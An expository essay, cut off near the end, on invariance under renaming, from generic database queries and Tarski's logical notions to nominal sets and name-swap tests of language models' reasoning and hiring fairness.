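# Invariance under renaming as a test of reasoning in AI systems

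## What does it mean for a procedure not to depend on names?

A procedure is invariant under renaming if swapping the names in its input for other names changes its output only by swapping the same names there. For example, if every town on a map is relabeled, a program that finds the shortest route between two towns should find the same route under the new labels. The property comes from database theory, which since about 1980 has treated it as part of the definition of a query. More recently, researchers have used it to test AI systems. A language model may get a problem right because the same names appeared in similar stories in its training text, without working through how the named things are related. Changing only the names is one way to check for this.

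### One equation

A relational database is a set of names with some relations over them. The names might be employees, towns or part numbers. A relation is the set of combinations of names for which something holds, so "manages" would be a set of pairs, each with a manager and an employee. A query is a function that takes a database and returns a new relation, such as the set of employees who manage nobody. Queries written in different languages count as the same query here if they return the same answer for every database.

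A renaming is a permutation of the set of all possible names. It is a rule, usually written ρ, that sends every name to some name, never sends two names to the same one, and misses none. To rename a database I, apply ρ to every name wherever it occurs; the result is ρ(I). Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu, in *Expressiveness and Complexity*, a part of their 1995 textbook *Foundations of Databases*, call a query q generic if every database I and every renaming ρ satisfy

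q(ρ(I)) = ρ(q(I)).

A procedure is renaming-invariant (mathematicians say "equivariant") if renaming the data and then running the procedure gives the same result as running it on the original data and then renaming the answer. A generic query is a renaming-invariant query.

The word "invariant" can mislead, because the answer should usually change when the names do. Suppose that Kim manages nobody, that Lee manages three people, and that a query for employees who manage nobody returns Kim. If we swap the names Kim and Lee everywhere in the data, the query should return Lee, because the person who manages nobody now has that name. A query that still returned Kim would have picked out somebody with three subordinates. The answer must pick out the same position in the relations and give the new name of whoever holds it. Only an answer with no names in it, such as yes or no, must stay the same,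 since ρ has nothing to act on.

Groz, Hidders and colleagues (2026), in *On the generic information capacity of relational schemas*, sum up the idea as "only equalities matter". A generic query can use whether two entries are the same name, but not a name's length, alphabetical position or size as a number. One function they give that breaks this rule turns each pair of numbers (x, y) into 2ˣ·3ʸ, so (1, 2) becomes 18. If the names 1 and 5 are swapped in the input, it becomes (5, 2) and the function returns 288, but making the same swap in the original output leaves it at 18. The two results differ because the function does arithmetic on the names.

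### A graph with four arrows

The textbook's example is a directed graph, which is a set of points, or nodes, with arrows between them. The database I holds four arrows: a→b, b→a, a→c and b→c. The query that returns every node with an arrow leading out gives the answer {a, b}.

Let ρ send a to b, b to c, c to d, and d back to a, so that it is a permutation. The renamed database contains b→c, c→b, b→d and c→d, and the query now returns {b, c}. Renaming the old answer {a, b} also gives {b, c}, so the equation holds. Returning {a, b} again would make no sense, because the renamed database has no node called a.

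A different renaming, ρ, swaps a and b and leaves c alone. The arrow a→b becomes b→a, and b→a becomes a→b; a→c becomes b→c, and b→c becomes a→c. These are the original four arrows, and the order of elements in a relation doesn't matter because a relation is a set, so ρ(I) = I. A renaming that turns a problem into itself is an automorphism of that problem. This one reflects the identical roles of a and b, which each have one arrow to the other and one to c. No automorphism moves c, because it is the only node without an outgoing arrow.

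It follows that no generic query can put a in its answer and leave b out. The proof takes one line:

ρ(q(I)) = q(ρ(I)) = q(I).

Let ρ be the renaming that exchanges a and b, and suppose it leaves the database I unchanged, so that ρ(I) = I. Because the query q is generic, ρ(q(I)) = q(ρ(I)), and because ρ(I) and I are the same database, q(ρ(I)) = q(I). The exchange therefore leaves the answer q(I) unchanged too. If a is in the answer, then b is in the renamed answer, which is the same set, so b is also in the answer. By the same argument, if b is in the answer, so is a.

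The proof of this lemma does not depend on what q computes, so the lemma holds for every generic query. The three nodes have eight subsets, but a generic query on this graph can return only four of them: the empty set, {c}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. No generic query can return {a} alone, whatever language it is written in. The restriction also applies to generic queries that return pairs. If such a query returns (a, b), it must also return (b, a).

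The orbit of a problem is the set of all versions of it that renaming can produce. If the names in the four-arrow graph must be letters of the English alphabet, there are 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 ways to label the three nodes. Because a and b are exchangeable, this counts each database twice, leaving 7,800 different databases. As long as the correct answer changes with the names, a generic query is either right on all 7,800 or wrong on all of them.

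### Queries that mention a name

Real queries often name a particular individual. "Which nodes have an arrow to b?" is a legitimate query, and its answer on the four-arrow graph is {a}. This answer separates a from b, so by the lemma the query cannot be generic. We can also check this directly. Exchanging a and b leaves the data unchanged, so the query still returns {a}, but renaming the original answer gives {b}.

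The remedy is to list the exceptions in a finite set C of fixed names, which the procedure may treat specially. A query is C-generic if the equation holds for every renaming that leaves each member of C unchanged. The query about b is {b}-generic. For example, swapping a and c while keeping b fixed changes the arrows to c→b, b→c, c→a and b→a. Only c now has an arrow to b, so the new answer is {c}, which is also what the renaming turns the old answer {a} into. A query is generic in the strict sense if it is C-generic with C empty.

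Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu remove the exception by putting b into the database as the only entry of an extra relation, "the special node", and asking which nodes have an arrow to the special node. The new query gives the same answer but contains no name. It is generic without qualification, because any renaming of b also changes the entry in the extra relation. The dependence on b has moved from the procedure to the data, so we can only ask whether a procedure depends on names once we have specified what its input contains.

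### Where the requirement came from

Edgar Codd of IBM introduced the relational model of databases in 1970, and by the end of the decade theorists wanted to know which queries a database language should be able to express. Bancilhon (1978), in *On the completeness of query languages for relational data bases*, and Jan Paredaens, in a paper of the same year, asked whether, given a single database and a single relation over its names, some formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some") defines that relation. According to Van Gucht's summary in *BP-Completeness*, such a formula exists exactly when every automorphism of the database is also an automorphism of the relation. The lemma about a and b therefore has a converse. In the four-arrow graph, symmetry rules out half of the eight sets of nodes, and first-order logic can define all the others.

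Bancilhon called this result "static" and acknowledged that the formula may depend on the database. For example, if a relation lists direct flights, its transitive closure lists every pair of cities connected by a chain of flights. Some first-order formula yields the closure for any particular table of flights, but no single first-order formula does so for all tables.

Alfred Aho and Jeffrey Ullman reached the general principle in 1979, independently of the other two according to *Fully Generic Queries* (Surinx, Van den Bussche and Virtema, 2019). The full definition came in 1980, when *Computable Queries for Relational Data Bases* (Chandra and Harel) required a query to be computable and to satisfy a "consistency criterion", which is the equation above in slightly different notation. Unlike the 1978 condition, this criterion compares answers across databases. Suppose a rule returns {a, b}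 on the four-arrow graph and {d} on its renamed copy with nodes b, c and d. Each answer respects the symmetries of its own graph, so both satisfy the 1978 condition. The rule is still inconsistent, because it picks the nodes with arrows out in the first graph and the node without them in the second, though only the labels changed. Every renaming test of an AI system looks for this kind of inconsistency.

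Chandra and Harel had a practical motive. Their example is a company database with employees, ages and managers, and one query they reject asks for "the name of the first employee in the data base". They reject it because a relation is a set of records, and a set has no first member. A computer has to store the records in some order, so a program could return the one at the top. But as Gurevich (2023) explains in *The umbilical cord of finite model theory*, that order is an accident of storage and varies from one machine to another, so two hosts with the same data may give different answers. A query for the youngest employee fails the criterion too, unless the data include an ordering of ages. Database designers call the underlying policy data independence. Users should see the facts, and how a machine encodes them should make no difference.

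The term "C-generic" dates from a 1984 paper by Richard Hull and Chee Yap. Surinx and colleagues point out that genericity coincides with the definition of a *logical* notion that the logician Alfred Tarski proposed in 1966. This helps explain why anyone would expect a test with swapped names to reveal something about reasoning rather than tidy software design.

### From queries to policies

A policy is a rule that maps what a system is given to what it does or says. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) defines a language model's policy as a mapping from prompts to probability distributions over responses. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) uses a finer definition, in which the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The coarser definition is enough for renaming, because we only need to compare finished answers.

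The equation applies to language models almost unchanged. In *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) write it as D(gx) = gD(x), where D is the model's procedure for producing an answer, x is the problem and g is a transformation that should not affect what counts as correct. Many models choose their responses partly at random, so for these Hong and colleagues compare distributions. Once the renaming is undone in each response to the renamed prompt, the probabilities should match those for the original prompt, so a single pair of unequal responses proves little.

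The four-arrow graph makes a small text problem:

> All roads are one-way. One road leads from Arden to Bray, one from Bray to Arden, one from Arden to Corley, and one from Bray to Corley. Which town has no road leading out?

The answer is Corley. Now replace Arden by Bray, Bray by Corley and Corley by Dunmore:

> All roads are one-way. Roads lead from Bray to Corley, from Corley to Bray, from Bray to Dunmore, and from Corley to Dunmore. Which town has no road leading out?

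A renaming-invariant policy that said "Corley" the first time says "Dunmore" the second. A policy that says "Corley" both times has repeated a word and changed its answer, for Corley now has two roads out. And a policy that says "Bray" and then "Corley" satisfies the equation perfectly while being wrong twice, which is why Hong and colleagues keep the property separate from correctness. (The problem has a single right answer on purpose; ties between equally good towns bring a difficulty of their own.)

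The check is simpler when the answer contains no names. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give models premises and a conclusion and ask for a verdict of True, False or Unknown. "All birds can fly" and "Tweety is a bird" imply that Tweety can fly, so the verdict is True. Replacing "Tweety" with "Mog" throughout should not change the verdict.

In the road problem, only the town names changed. "Road", "from" and "no" stayed because the problem cannot be stated without them. These words belong to C, while the town names are interchangeable names, which can be swapped without altering the task. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) divide a model's vocabulary the same way, into tokens with a fixed identity and tokens that a renaming may permute. Their standard case is the bound variable: λx.x+1 and λy.y+1 are two spellings of the function that adds one. A database query mentions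 a few names that belong to C and treats infinitely many others alike, whereas in ordinary language nearly every word belongs to C. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) tried the opposite extreme, with C empty, so that a model must give the sequence aab the same probability as bba. The paper described this requirement as far too strong for most practical applications.

Many researchers seem to assume that renaming-invariance distinguishes reasoning from reliance on names, at least in the sense that a system without it is not reasoning. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, observes that the usual reason for denying that language models reason is that they are not invariant under irrelevant changes to a problem. He is sceptical about the reverse inference, from invariance to reasoning, and holds that measurements of invariance would show only how stable a model's mapping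 from text to text is.

The road problem gives some support to his doubt. Unlike a database relation, a text has an order, and renaming the towns doesn't change it. A policy that always gives the last town mentioned would answer "Corley" to the first version and "Dunmore" to the second. Both answers are right, and the policy would stay right under every renaming of the towns, even though it ignores how the roads connect them.

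## What information can a renaming-invariant procedure use?

The last-town policy uses the order of a text, which renaming preserves. In general, a renaming-invariant procedure can use anything that every renaming preserves. Theorists have worked out exactly how much information this is for databases, where the order of the records carries none.

### Which answers one database allows

The lemma about the four-arrow graph shows that a generic query cannot separate names that an automorphism exchanges. The theorem of Bancilhon and Paredaens shows that this is almost the only restriction. In Surinx and colleagues' version, some generic query takes a database A to a relation B exactly when B contains only names from A and every automorphism of A is also an automorphism of B.

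The condition on names rules out answers containing names that are not in the input. If a query returned Dunmore for a map without Dunmore on it, we could swap Dunmore with Elmford, a name that appears neither on the map nor in the answer. The swap leaves the map unchanged, so the answer should stay the same too, but the renamed answer contains Elmford instead of Dunmore.

Chandra and Harel show that the two conditions are sufficient by defining a query that returns ρ(B) whenever its input is ρ(A) for some renaming ρ, and has no answer for any other input. The definition would be ambiguous only if two renamings, ρ and σ, turned A into the same database but turned B into different relations. If they turn A into the same database, then applying ρ and undoing σ turns A into itself. This combined renaming is an automorphism of A, and therefore of B, so ρ(B) and σ(B) are the same relation.

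First-order logic is enough to define B because it can describe a finite database completely. For the set {a, b} in the four-arrow graph, this formula works: "there are nodes y and z, different from x and from each other, with arrows x→y, y→x, x→z and y→z, and the graph has no other nodes or arrows". It is true if x is a or b, false if x is c, and contains no names. But it works only for this graph and its renamed copies. Adding one arrow makes the formula false of every node.

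How much the theorem rules out depends on how symmetric the database is. If three towns form a one-way ring, a→b→c→a, rotating the names leaves the ring unchanged, so a generic query for a set of towns must return all three or none. Removing the road from c to a leaves the chain a→b→c, whose only automorphism is the one that moves nothing, so all eight sets of towns are possible answers. For problems with an irregular structure like this, symmetry rules out no answer, right or wrong. The equation only requires that a procedure that picks the middle town in one chain also pick the middle town in every renamed copy.

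### A machine that only copies and compares names

The theorem covers one database at a time. In 1993, Richard Hull and Jianwen Su used a modified Turing machine to give a matching result for queries treated as general rules that apply across databases. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite list of instructions. An ordinary Turing machine has to spell out names in a finite alphabet, such as 0s and 1s, so its instructions can depend on the spelling.

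Hull and Su's version, the domain Turing machine, stores each whole name in a single cell. As Surinx and colleagues describe it, the machine also has a register that holds one name. Its only operations on names are copying a name from the current cell into the register, copying the name in the register into the cell, and testing whether the two names are equal.

These operations are enough to find the town with no road leading out. The tape lists the roads as pairs: (Arden, Bray), (Bray, Arden), (Arden, Corley), (Bray, Corley). The machine copies each town in turn into its register and compares it with the starting town of each pair. Only Corley has no match, so the machine writes Corley as its answer. If we rename the towns, every comparison has the same result, so the machine goes through the same steps and writes Corley's new name.

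For this reason, a domain Turing machine can compute only generic queries. Hull and Su also proved the converse: for every computable generic query, there is a domain Turing machine that computes it. Computing these queries therefore requires no operations on names other than copying and comparing them. If an ordinary Turing machine computes a generic query under one binary encoding of names, it computes the same query under every other binary encoding.

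A renaming-invariant procedure can still use the order in which its input is listed. The listings {1, 2, 3}, {3, 2, 1} and {2, 1, 2, 1, 3, 3} all describe the same set, and a machine computes a query only if it gives the right answer for every such listing. A domain Turing machine that copies out the last name on its tape, like the last-town policy, respects every renaming. But it does not compute a query, because a different listing of the same roads could change its answer. A renaming test that presents problems as text, always in the same order, leaves this information available to a model.

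### Allowing more or fewer changes

A procedure can use more information if it has to respect only some permutations of the names. Suppose one table lists flats with their rents, another lists budgets, and a query returns the flats whose rent is within some budget. If the only budget is 700, a flat at 500 qualifies. If we swap the numbers 500 and 900 throughout, the flat costs 900 and no longer qualifies, so the query is not generic. But the query does respect every renaming that preserves order, such as adding 100 to every number.

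*An Ehrenfeucht-Fraisse Game Approach to Collapse Results in Database Theory* credits Paredaens, Van den Bussche and Van Gucht with the general point: the right notion of genericity depends on the context in which people interpret the data. For ages or prices, a procedure should be free to use order. (Whether it can also save time by using an order on mere labels is a separate question.)

In 1997, Catriel Beeri, Tova Milo and Paula Ta-Shma introduced a stronger requirement. A query q is fully generic if q(f(I)) = f(q(I)) for *every* function f from names to names, including functions that give two things the same name. Projection, which keeps, drops or rearranges columns, is fully generic. Surinx and colleagues work through a query that turns each pair (x, y) into the triple (y, x, y). The result is (f(y), f(x), f(y)) whether we apply f before or after the query.

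Intersection is not invariant under functions that can give two people the same name. Suppose Kim was the only visitor on Monday and Lee the only visitor on Tuesday, and let f rename both people Kim. Nobody came on both days, so the intersection is empty, and applying f to it leaves it empty. If we apply f to the lists first, each day's list becomes {Kim}, and so does the intersection. Intersection depends on matches, and f has created one that was not in the data. A permutation never gives two people the same name, so intersection is still generic in the ordinary sense.

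A fully generic procedure therefore cannot test whether two values are equal. Surinx and colleagues confirm this by showing that domain Turing machines without an equality test compute exactly the computable fully generic queries.

A fully generic query, which must be invariant even under renamings that give different things the same name, can use very little information. For example, if f renames every town on a road map Arden, any map with at least one road becomes a single road from Arden to Arden. A yes-or-no answer contains no names for f to change, so a fully generic yes-or-no query must give the same answer for all these maps. It can only distinguish maps with roads from maps without any. It can't establish that Corley has no road out, because that requires comparing Corley with the towns where roads start. A tester who accidentally gave two towns the same name would therefore be setting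 a different problem, and a model that changed its answer might be right to do so.

Full genericity is closely related to parametric polymorphism in programming, where the same code works for data of every type. A function that reverses a list, for example, works the same way whether the list contains numbers or names. John Reynolds developed the theory in 1983, and Philip Wadler drew out its consequences in *Theorems for Free!* (1989). The type of such a function is enough to show that applying any f to each element and then reversing the list gives the same result as reversing first and then applying f. This is the equation for full genericity, with lists in place of relations. Beeri, Milo and Ta-Shma, in *Genericity and parametricity*, showed that the two properties are closely related although neither includes the other, and hoped that type-checking software could verify such invariances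 automatically. Longo, Milsted and Soloviev (1993), in *The genericity theorem and the notion of parametricity in the polymorphic λ-calculus*, proved that under a reasonable condition two polymorphic functions that agree on a single type agree on all types.

### Tarski's definition of a logical notion

Tarski arrived at the same invariance condition from geometry. *What are Logical Notions?* (Tarski, 1986), a 1966 lecture published after his death, starts from Felix Klein's idea of classifying geometries by the transformations that leave their notions unchanged. Uniform enlargement leaves every notion of ordinary Euclidean geometry unchanged, so none of them distinguishes a metre from a yard. Affine geometry also allows transformations that change the ratios of distances but keep straight lines straight, so all triangles are alike, though a triangle still differs from a quadrangle. Topology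 allows any continuous deformation, so a polygon is the same as a circle, but one triangle still differs from two.

Each step adds transformations and removes distinctions. Tarski proposed allowing every one-to-one transformation of the world onto itself and calling whatever stays unchanged under all of them "logical". He also described the opposite extreme, in which we name four points in space and allow only the transformations that leave them where they are. The only one left is the transformation that moves nothing. Similarly, each name we add to the set C of fixed names reduces the number of renamings that a procedure has to respect.

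No individual satisfies Tarski's condition, since some transformation always carries it to a different individual. The only classes that satisfy it are the class of everything and the empty class. Four relations between two things satisfy it: the relation that always holds, the one that never holds, identity and difference. A permutation can carry any pair of different things to any other such pair, so a relation that satisfies the condition must hold for every pair of different things or for none. By the same reasoning, either everything must have the relation to itself or nothing must. These two choices are independent, so there are four possible relations.

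A renaming-invariant property of a class can depend only on how many members the class has, so Tarski called our logic "a logic of number". The words "not", "or", "every" and "some" also have meanings that are invariant under renaming. For example, whether "some" applies depends only on whether a class has at least one member.

McGee (1996), in *Logical operations*, showed that an operation on any given domain (the collection of things under discussion) is invariant under all permutations if and only if it can be defined from identity, "not", "or" and "some", using infinitely long formulas where necessary. This result resembles the Bancilhon–Paredaens theorem and has a similar weakness to the dependence of Bancilhon's formula on the database. Kennedy and Väänänen (2021), in *Logicality and Model Classes*, point out that McGee's defining formula depends on the size of the domain.

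### Wombats

McGee also found an operation that passes Tarski's test but shouldn't, because what it does depends on whether the domain contains wombats. "Wombat disjunction" joins two sentences, and works like "or" if the domain contains wombats and like "and" if it doesn't. Permuting the things in a domain can't add or remove wombats, so the operation is invariant under every permutation of every domain.

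According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* (2005), McGee and the philosopher Gila Sher both repair the criterion by also requiring invariance when a whole domain is replaced, one-to-one, by another of the same size. Wombat disjunction fails this test because it switches from "or" to "and" when we replace every wombat with a wallaby.

The database definition doesn't need this repair, because ρ permutes all possible names and can bring in names from outside the data. A test can still miss a policy's dependence on a particular name if it only shuffles the names already in the problem. Suppose a policy works out the roads correctly whenever a problem mentions Arden, and otherwise answers with the first town in the text. If we only shuffle Arden, Bray and Corley among themselves, Arden is always present, and the policy passes every time. We need new names to expose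 the policy's dependence on Arden.

Even the repaired criterion permits operations that change with the size of the domain, as McGee acknowledged. Bonnay's *Logicality and Invariance* gives the example of a quantifier that means "some" on finite domains and "every" on infinite ones. No one-to-one replacement turns a finite domain into an infinite one, so the quantifier meets the criterion. Similarly, a policy could solve every map with up to ten towns, answer with the first town in the text for larger maps, and still be renaming-invariant on all of them.

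### How much mathematics should count as logic?

In *Logic, Logics, and Logicism*, Feferman objected that Tarski's criterion, as extended by Sher, turns too much mathematics into logic and doesn't explain what makes an operation the *same* operation on domains of different sizes. Permutations don't change the number of things in a class, so "there are uncountably many" counts as a logical expression. Bonnay adds that the infinitely long formulas can state the continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite sizes that the standard axioms of set theory leave undecided. Feferman also objected that notions like "uncountably many" are not "absolute", because a set's infinite size can differ between models of set theory, whereas whether it is empty does not.

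Feferman's remedy was to allow more transformations, including maps that merge different things as long as these stand in the same relations. Ashok Chandra had used such maps in 1981 to characterise the database queries that need no equality test. When restricted to operations on one-place predicates, Feferman's criterion yields first-order logic without equality.

Bonnay doubts that this restriction is justified. Without it, we again get the infinitely long formulas, but without equality. He also thinks that the reasons for excluding "uncountably many" are not necessarily reasons for excluding "exactly five". He proposes treating two structures as alike if we can keep matching their elements one at a time, always finding a partner that has the same relations to the elements already matched. The rational numbers and the real numbers, each in their usual order, are alike in this sense, although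 there are more real numbers. This criterion keeps "finitely many" and every finite number but does not distinguish between infinite sizes. Feferman (2010), in *Set-theoretical Invariance Criteria for Logicality*, instead combined invariance with a strict form of absoluteness and showed that together they give exactly first-order logic.

Sher accepts that logic includes these mathematical notions. *Invariance and Logicality in Perspective* defends the criterion partly by comparison with physics, whose laws are invariant under changes of inertial frame. Tarski answered "As you wish" to the question of whether set membership is a logical notion. It is logical if we build sets in levels above the individuals, but not if sets and individuals belong to a single domain. Database theorists make the same kind of choice when they decide whether to put a special node in the query or in the data.

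According to Kennedy and Väänänen, the only apparent consensus is that invariance is necessary but not sufficient for being logical. I put more weight on a point of Bonnay's, which also applies outside logic.

 

Invariance is useful only once someone has decided which differences should matter. In a renaming test, the designer decides this by choosing which names are interchangeable. Allowing more transformations increases generality, but if we allowed so many that any two structures of the same format counted as alike, the only invariant operations would be trivial ones that always give the same verdict.

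### One function, many processes

The dispute about infinite sizes hardly affects databases and test problems, because they are finite. Another objection to Tarski's criterion, which Timothy McCarthy raised in 1981, does affect them. He argued that whether an expression is logical depends on both the function it stands for and how we specify that function.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a connective, #, from McGee's paper. "#P" is true when P is not true and water is H₂O. Since water is H₂O, # reverses truth values just as "not" does, and it passes every invariance test that "not" passes. But fully understanding # requires knowing some chemistry.

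McGee replied that a connective is logical only if its invariance follows from its meaning. This excludes #, but it seems to admit a connective that means "P is not true and there are no male widows", since the meaning of "widow" guarantees the second part. Sher replied that a logical term is nothing more than the function it stands for, so "not" and # are two notations for one term. On her view "P or #P" is a logical truth, which the encyclopedia calls counterintuitive. The encyclopedia concludes that invariance is at best a necessary condition, because the criterion depends only on which operation an expression stands for, not on what the expression means.

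A program's steps can likewise depend on names even when the function it computes does not. Suppose a program finds towns with no road out by sorting the towns where roads start alphabetically, then using binary search to check whether each town is in that list. Each step of the search compares names alphabetically, so renaming Arden as Zennor changes the path the search takes. The program still finds the same towns under their new names, so it computes a generic query.

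Hull and Su's theorem guarantees that some domain Turing machine computes the same query by only copying and comparing names, but the sorting program need not work like that machine. Similarly, if a neural network's answers satisfied the equation for every problem and every renaming, some domain Turing machine could produce the same answers, but the network might get them in another way, perhaps even from a table of stored solutions.

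A function can also satisfy the equation even if no program can compute it. Chandra and Harel give the example of a query for the managers whose number of direct employees "encodes a true statement of first order arithmetic". If we number the statements of arithmetic, a manager with 5,000 direct employees belongs in the answer exactly when statement number 5,000 is true. Only the count matters, so renaming the staff changes nothing except the names in the answer. But no program can answer the query, because no program can decide which statements of arithmetic are true.

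## Which names may a test swap without changing the task?

Before running a renaming test, someone must decide which names may change and which must stay. The equation includes a set C of fixed names but doesn't specify how to choose them. The choice is easy for a database query, because C contains the names written in the query. For a problem in ordinary language, someone has to judge what each word contributes to the right answer, and this step requires most of the judgement in a renaming test.

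### The youngest employee

Suppose the staff table in Chandra and Harel's company database gives Kim's age as 30 and Lee's as 40. A query for the youngest employee returns Kim. Now swap 30 and 40 throughout the database, which the definition of a generic query permits because it treats an age as a name like any other. Lee is now the youngest, so the query returns Lee. But applying the same swap to the old answer still gives Kim, because that answer contains neither 30 nor 40. The two results differ, so the query breaks the equation, even though Chandra and Harel call it a reasonable one to ask.

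It fails because it uses the fact that 30 is less than 40, which the table doesn't contain. We can add that fact in a table called "lower" with one row, (30, 40), and have the query return the employees whose age has no other age below it according to that table. After the swap, the row reads (40, 30). Kim's age is 40, which the table now lists as the lower of the two, so the query still returns Kim and the equation holds. The new row is false as arithmetic, but this doesn't affect the result because the query takes the order only from the table.

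The repair that turned the name b into a special node works for any background knowledge that can be written as a relation. A tester can therefore supply the order as a relation and swap ages freely or, as with the rents and budgets, leave the order unstated and make only changes that preserve it. Surinx and colleagues cover both cases by requiring a query to commute with every renaming that preserves all the relations the query uses, whether or not a table stores them.

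Chandra and Harel's own solution was blunter. They divided names into two domains and let renamings act on only one. The other domain, which renamings leave unchanged, holds numbers and, where needed, character strings, so that a query can add up salaries or find the length of the longest department name.

If a test keeps ages fixed, a system may add them, multiply them or check whether they are prime. If the test preserves only their order, the system may compare them and do little else. Belegradek, Stolboushkin and Taitslin (1996), in *On Order-Generic Queries*, studied first-order queries that respect every order-preserving renaming, and found that one can rewrite any such query over the rational numbers without addition. So a tester who wants to know whether a system finds the youngest employee by comparing ages should change the ages and keep their order, because a system that has merely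 learned to pick anyone aged 23 may pass if the ages never change.

### Variables, numbers, cities and predicates

In formal languages, it is easy to tell which names a test may swap, because the grammar marks which symbols are only labels. Işık and Li call identifying interchangeable tokens "straightforward and domain-specific", which is true for their examples. One of their experiments gives a model a formula and asks for truth values that make it true. For "p and not q", the answer is p true, q false. Swapping the letters gives "q and not p", with the answer q true, p false. The task stays the same because the letters have no meaning outside the formula.

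Renaming must not give two different symbols the same name. *A New Approach to Abstract Syntax with Variable Binding* (Gabbay and Pitts, 2002) therefore swaps variables instead of overwriting one with another. For example, λx.yx is the function that takes an input x and applies y to it. Swapping x and y gives λy.xy, which has the same structure, whereas overwriting y with x gives λx.xx, which applies the input to itself.

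A test usually can't swap numerals without changing the task, because arithmetic depends on their values. Suppose Kim has 3 apples and buys 4 more, which makes 7. If we swap 4 and 5, Kim buys 5 and ends up with 8, but the swap leaves the old answer at 7, so a system that adds correctly fails the test. Bojańczyk (2025) points out in *Slightly Infinite Sets* that the only renaming of the natural numbers that preserves addition is the one that changes nothing, since it must send 0 to 0, then 1 to 1, and so on. A tester can still change the numbers and recalculate the answer, but that is a different test, because the new answer no longer follows from the old one by renaming.

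Sometimes a numeral is only a label. In "the number 12 bus takes 12 minutes", we could call the bus the 47, and the journey would still take 12 minutes, but find-and-replace would change both numbers. Chandra and Harel's formalism tags 12 as a name and 12 as a quantity, so that they count as different objects and renamings change only the name. A tester likewise has to replace a numeral only where it is used as a name.

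Words with a public meaning raise a further problem, because swapping them can change the right answer. The answer to "Kim is in Paris. Is Kim in France?" is yes. If we swap Paris and Rome, it becomes no, although an answer that contains no names should stay the same. The usual repair is to add the premises that Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy. After the swap, the problem states that Rome is in France, Paris is in Italy and Kim is in Rome. It follows that Kim is in France, so the answer is still yes, but two of the premises are now false. A model asked what follows from the premises should answer yes both times, but a model asked what is true should object to the second version. A tester who swaps real cities therefore has to tell the model which to do, or use invented towns instead.

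Predicates are the hardest to get right, because a puzzle can look complete when it isn't. If Kim is taller than Lee and Lee is taller than Mo, then Kim is taller than Mo. But if we replace "is taller than" with "is a friend of", we can't tell whether Kim is a friend of Mo. The first answer relied on an unstated rule that if one person is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, then the first is taller than the third. If we add that rule as a premise and rename the predicate throughout, the answer stays yes for any predicate, even a nonsense one such as "glims". Longer puzzles may have many gaps like this, which readers fill without noticing because they know, for example, that nobody is taller than himself and that Tuesday comes after Monday. No grammar marks these gaps, so what Işık and Li call straightforward for formal languages isn't straightforward here. One safeguard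 is to run the premises through a theorem-proving program that has no knowledge of English. If it can't derive the answer, something is missing and the predicates can't yet be swapped freely.

### Which names does an answer depend on?

Gabbay and Pitts wanted a better way for computers to reason about bound variables. Their theory, now called the theory of nominal sets, defines exactly which names an object depends on. A set of names supports an object if every renaming that leaves those names unchanged also leaves the object unchanged. If some finite set supports the object, there is a smallest such set, contained in all the others, which Gabbay and Pitts call the object's support. According to *Nominal semantics for predicate logic* (2023), the object "does not depend on" any name outside its support.

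The existence of a smallest set needs proof, because two quite different sets might both qualify. The proof uses three swaps. Suppose that swapping a with almost any other name leaves the object unchanged, and that the same is true of b. Then we can choose a third name c that can be swapped with either one without changing the object. Swapping a with c, then b with c, then a with c again exchanges a and b and puts c back where it was. None of these swaps changes the object, so exchanging a and b doesn't change it either.

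For example, the expression λx.yx has the support {x, y} as a string of characters. If we count expressions that differ only in the name of the bound variable x as the same object, its support is just {y}.

Functions have supports as well. Bayeh, Fu and Selinger (2026), in *The Category of Nominal Sets is Locally Monoidal Closed*, define the effect of a renaming π on a function f by

(π·f)(x) = π·f(π⁻¹·x).

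Applying a renaming π to a function f means undoing π on the input, running f, and redoing π on the result. The resulting function is f itself exactly when f commutes with π. A function's support is therefore the smallest set C for which it is C-generic, and a renaming-invariant function has empty support. The query for nodes with an arrow to b is both {b}-generic and {b, c}-generic, but its support is {b}. The policy that reads the roads properly only when Arden is on the map has support {Arden}. Bayeh and colleagues also note that every name in the output must come from the support of the function or the support of the input. If a policy with finite support answers "Paris" to a puzzle that doesn't contain that name, then Paris is in the policy's support.

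Some functions have no finite support. According to Gabbay and Pitts, a set of names has finite support only if it is finite or leaves out only finitely many names. If we imagine an endless supply of town names, the set of those with an even number of letters is infinite and leaves out infinitely many others. A policy that treated those towns differently would depend on names, but not on any finite list of them. The query for the youngest employee also has no finite support. However many ages we fix, there are always two others we can swap to change the answer, so the repair had to supply a whole relation rather than a few more exceptions.

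We use a renaming test to find which names a system's output depends on (its support), and then check whether the task allows that dependence. If a task has one right answer for each input, the right answers also form a function, which has its own support. A system that is always right computes that function, so it has the same support. When a system makes mistakes, the suspicious names are the ones in its support but not in the task's.

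The support records only which names matter, not how the system uses them. Paris is in the support of both a system that uses the fact that Paris is in France and one that answers yes whenever it sees the word "Paris". A licence that specifies only the name therefore permits both uses.

### Applicants' names

Bojańczyk uses John and Eve as examples of names and remarks that "Everybody knows that names have no structure beyond equality." That is true in his mathematics, but a name on a job application may suggest a person's race, gender or social class, and somebody has to decide whether an employer or its software may act on that.

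Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen language models with 24,024 pairs of applications to 6,006 real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Acting as a hiring manager, the model saw each application separately and answered yes or no to offering a telephone interview. Since the answer contains no names, a renaming-invariant model has to treat both applicants in a pair alike.

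The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B), and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after correction for the number of models.

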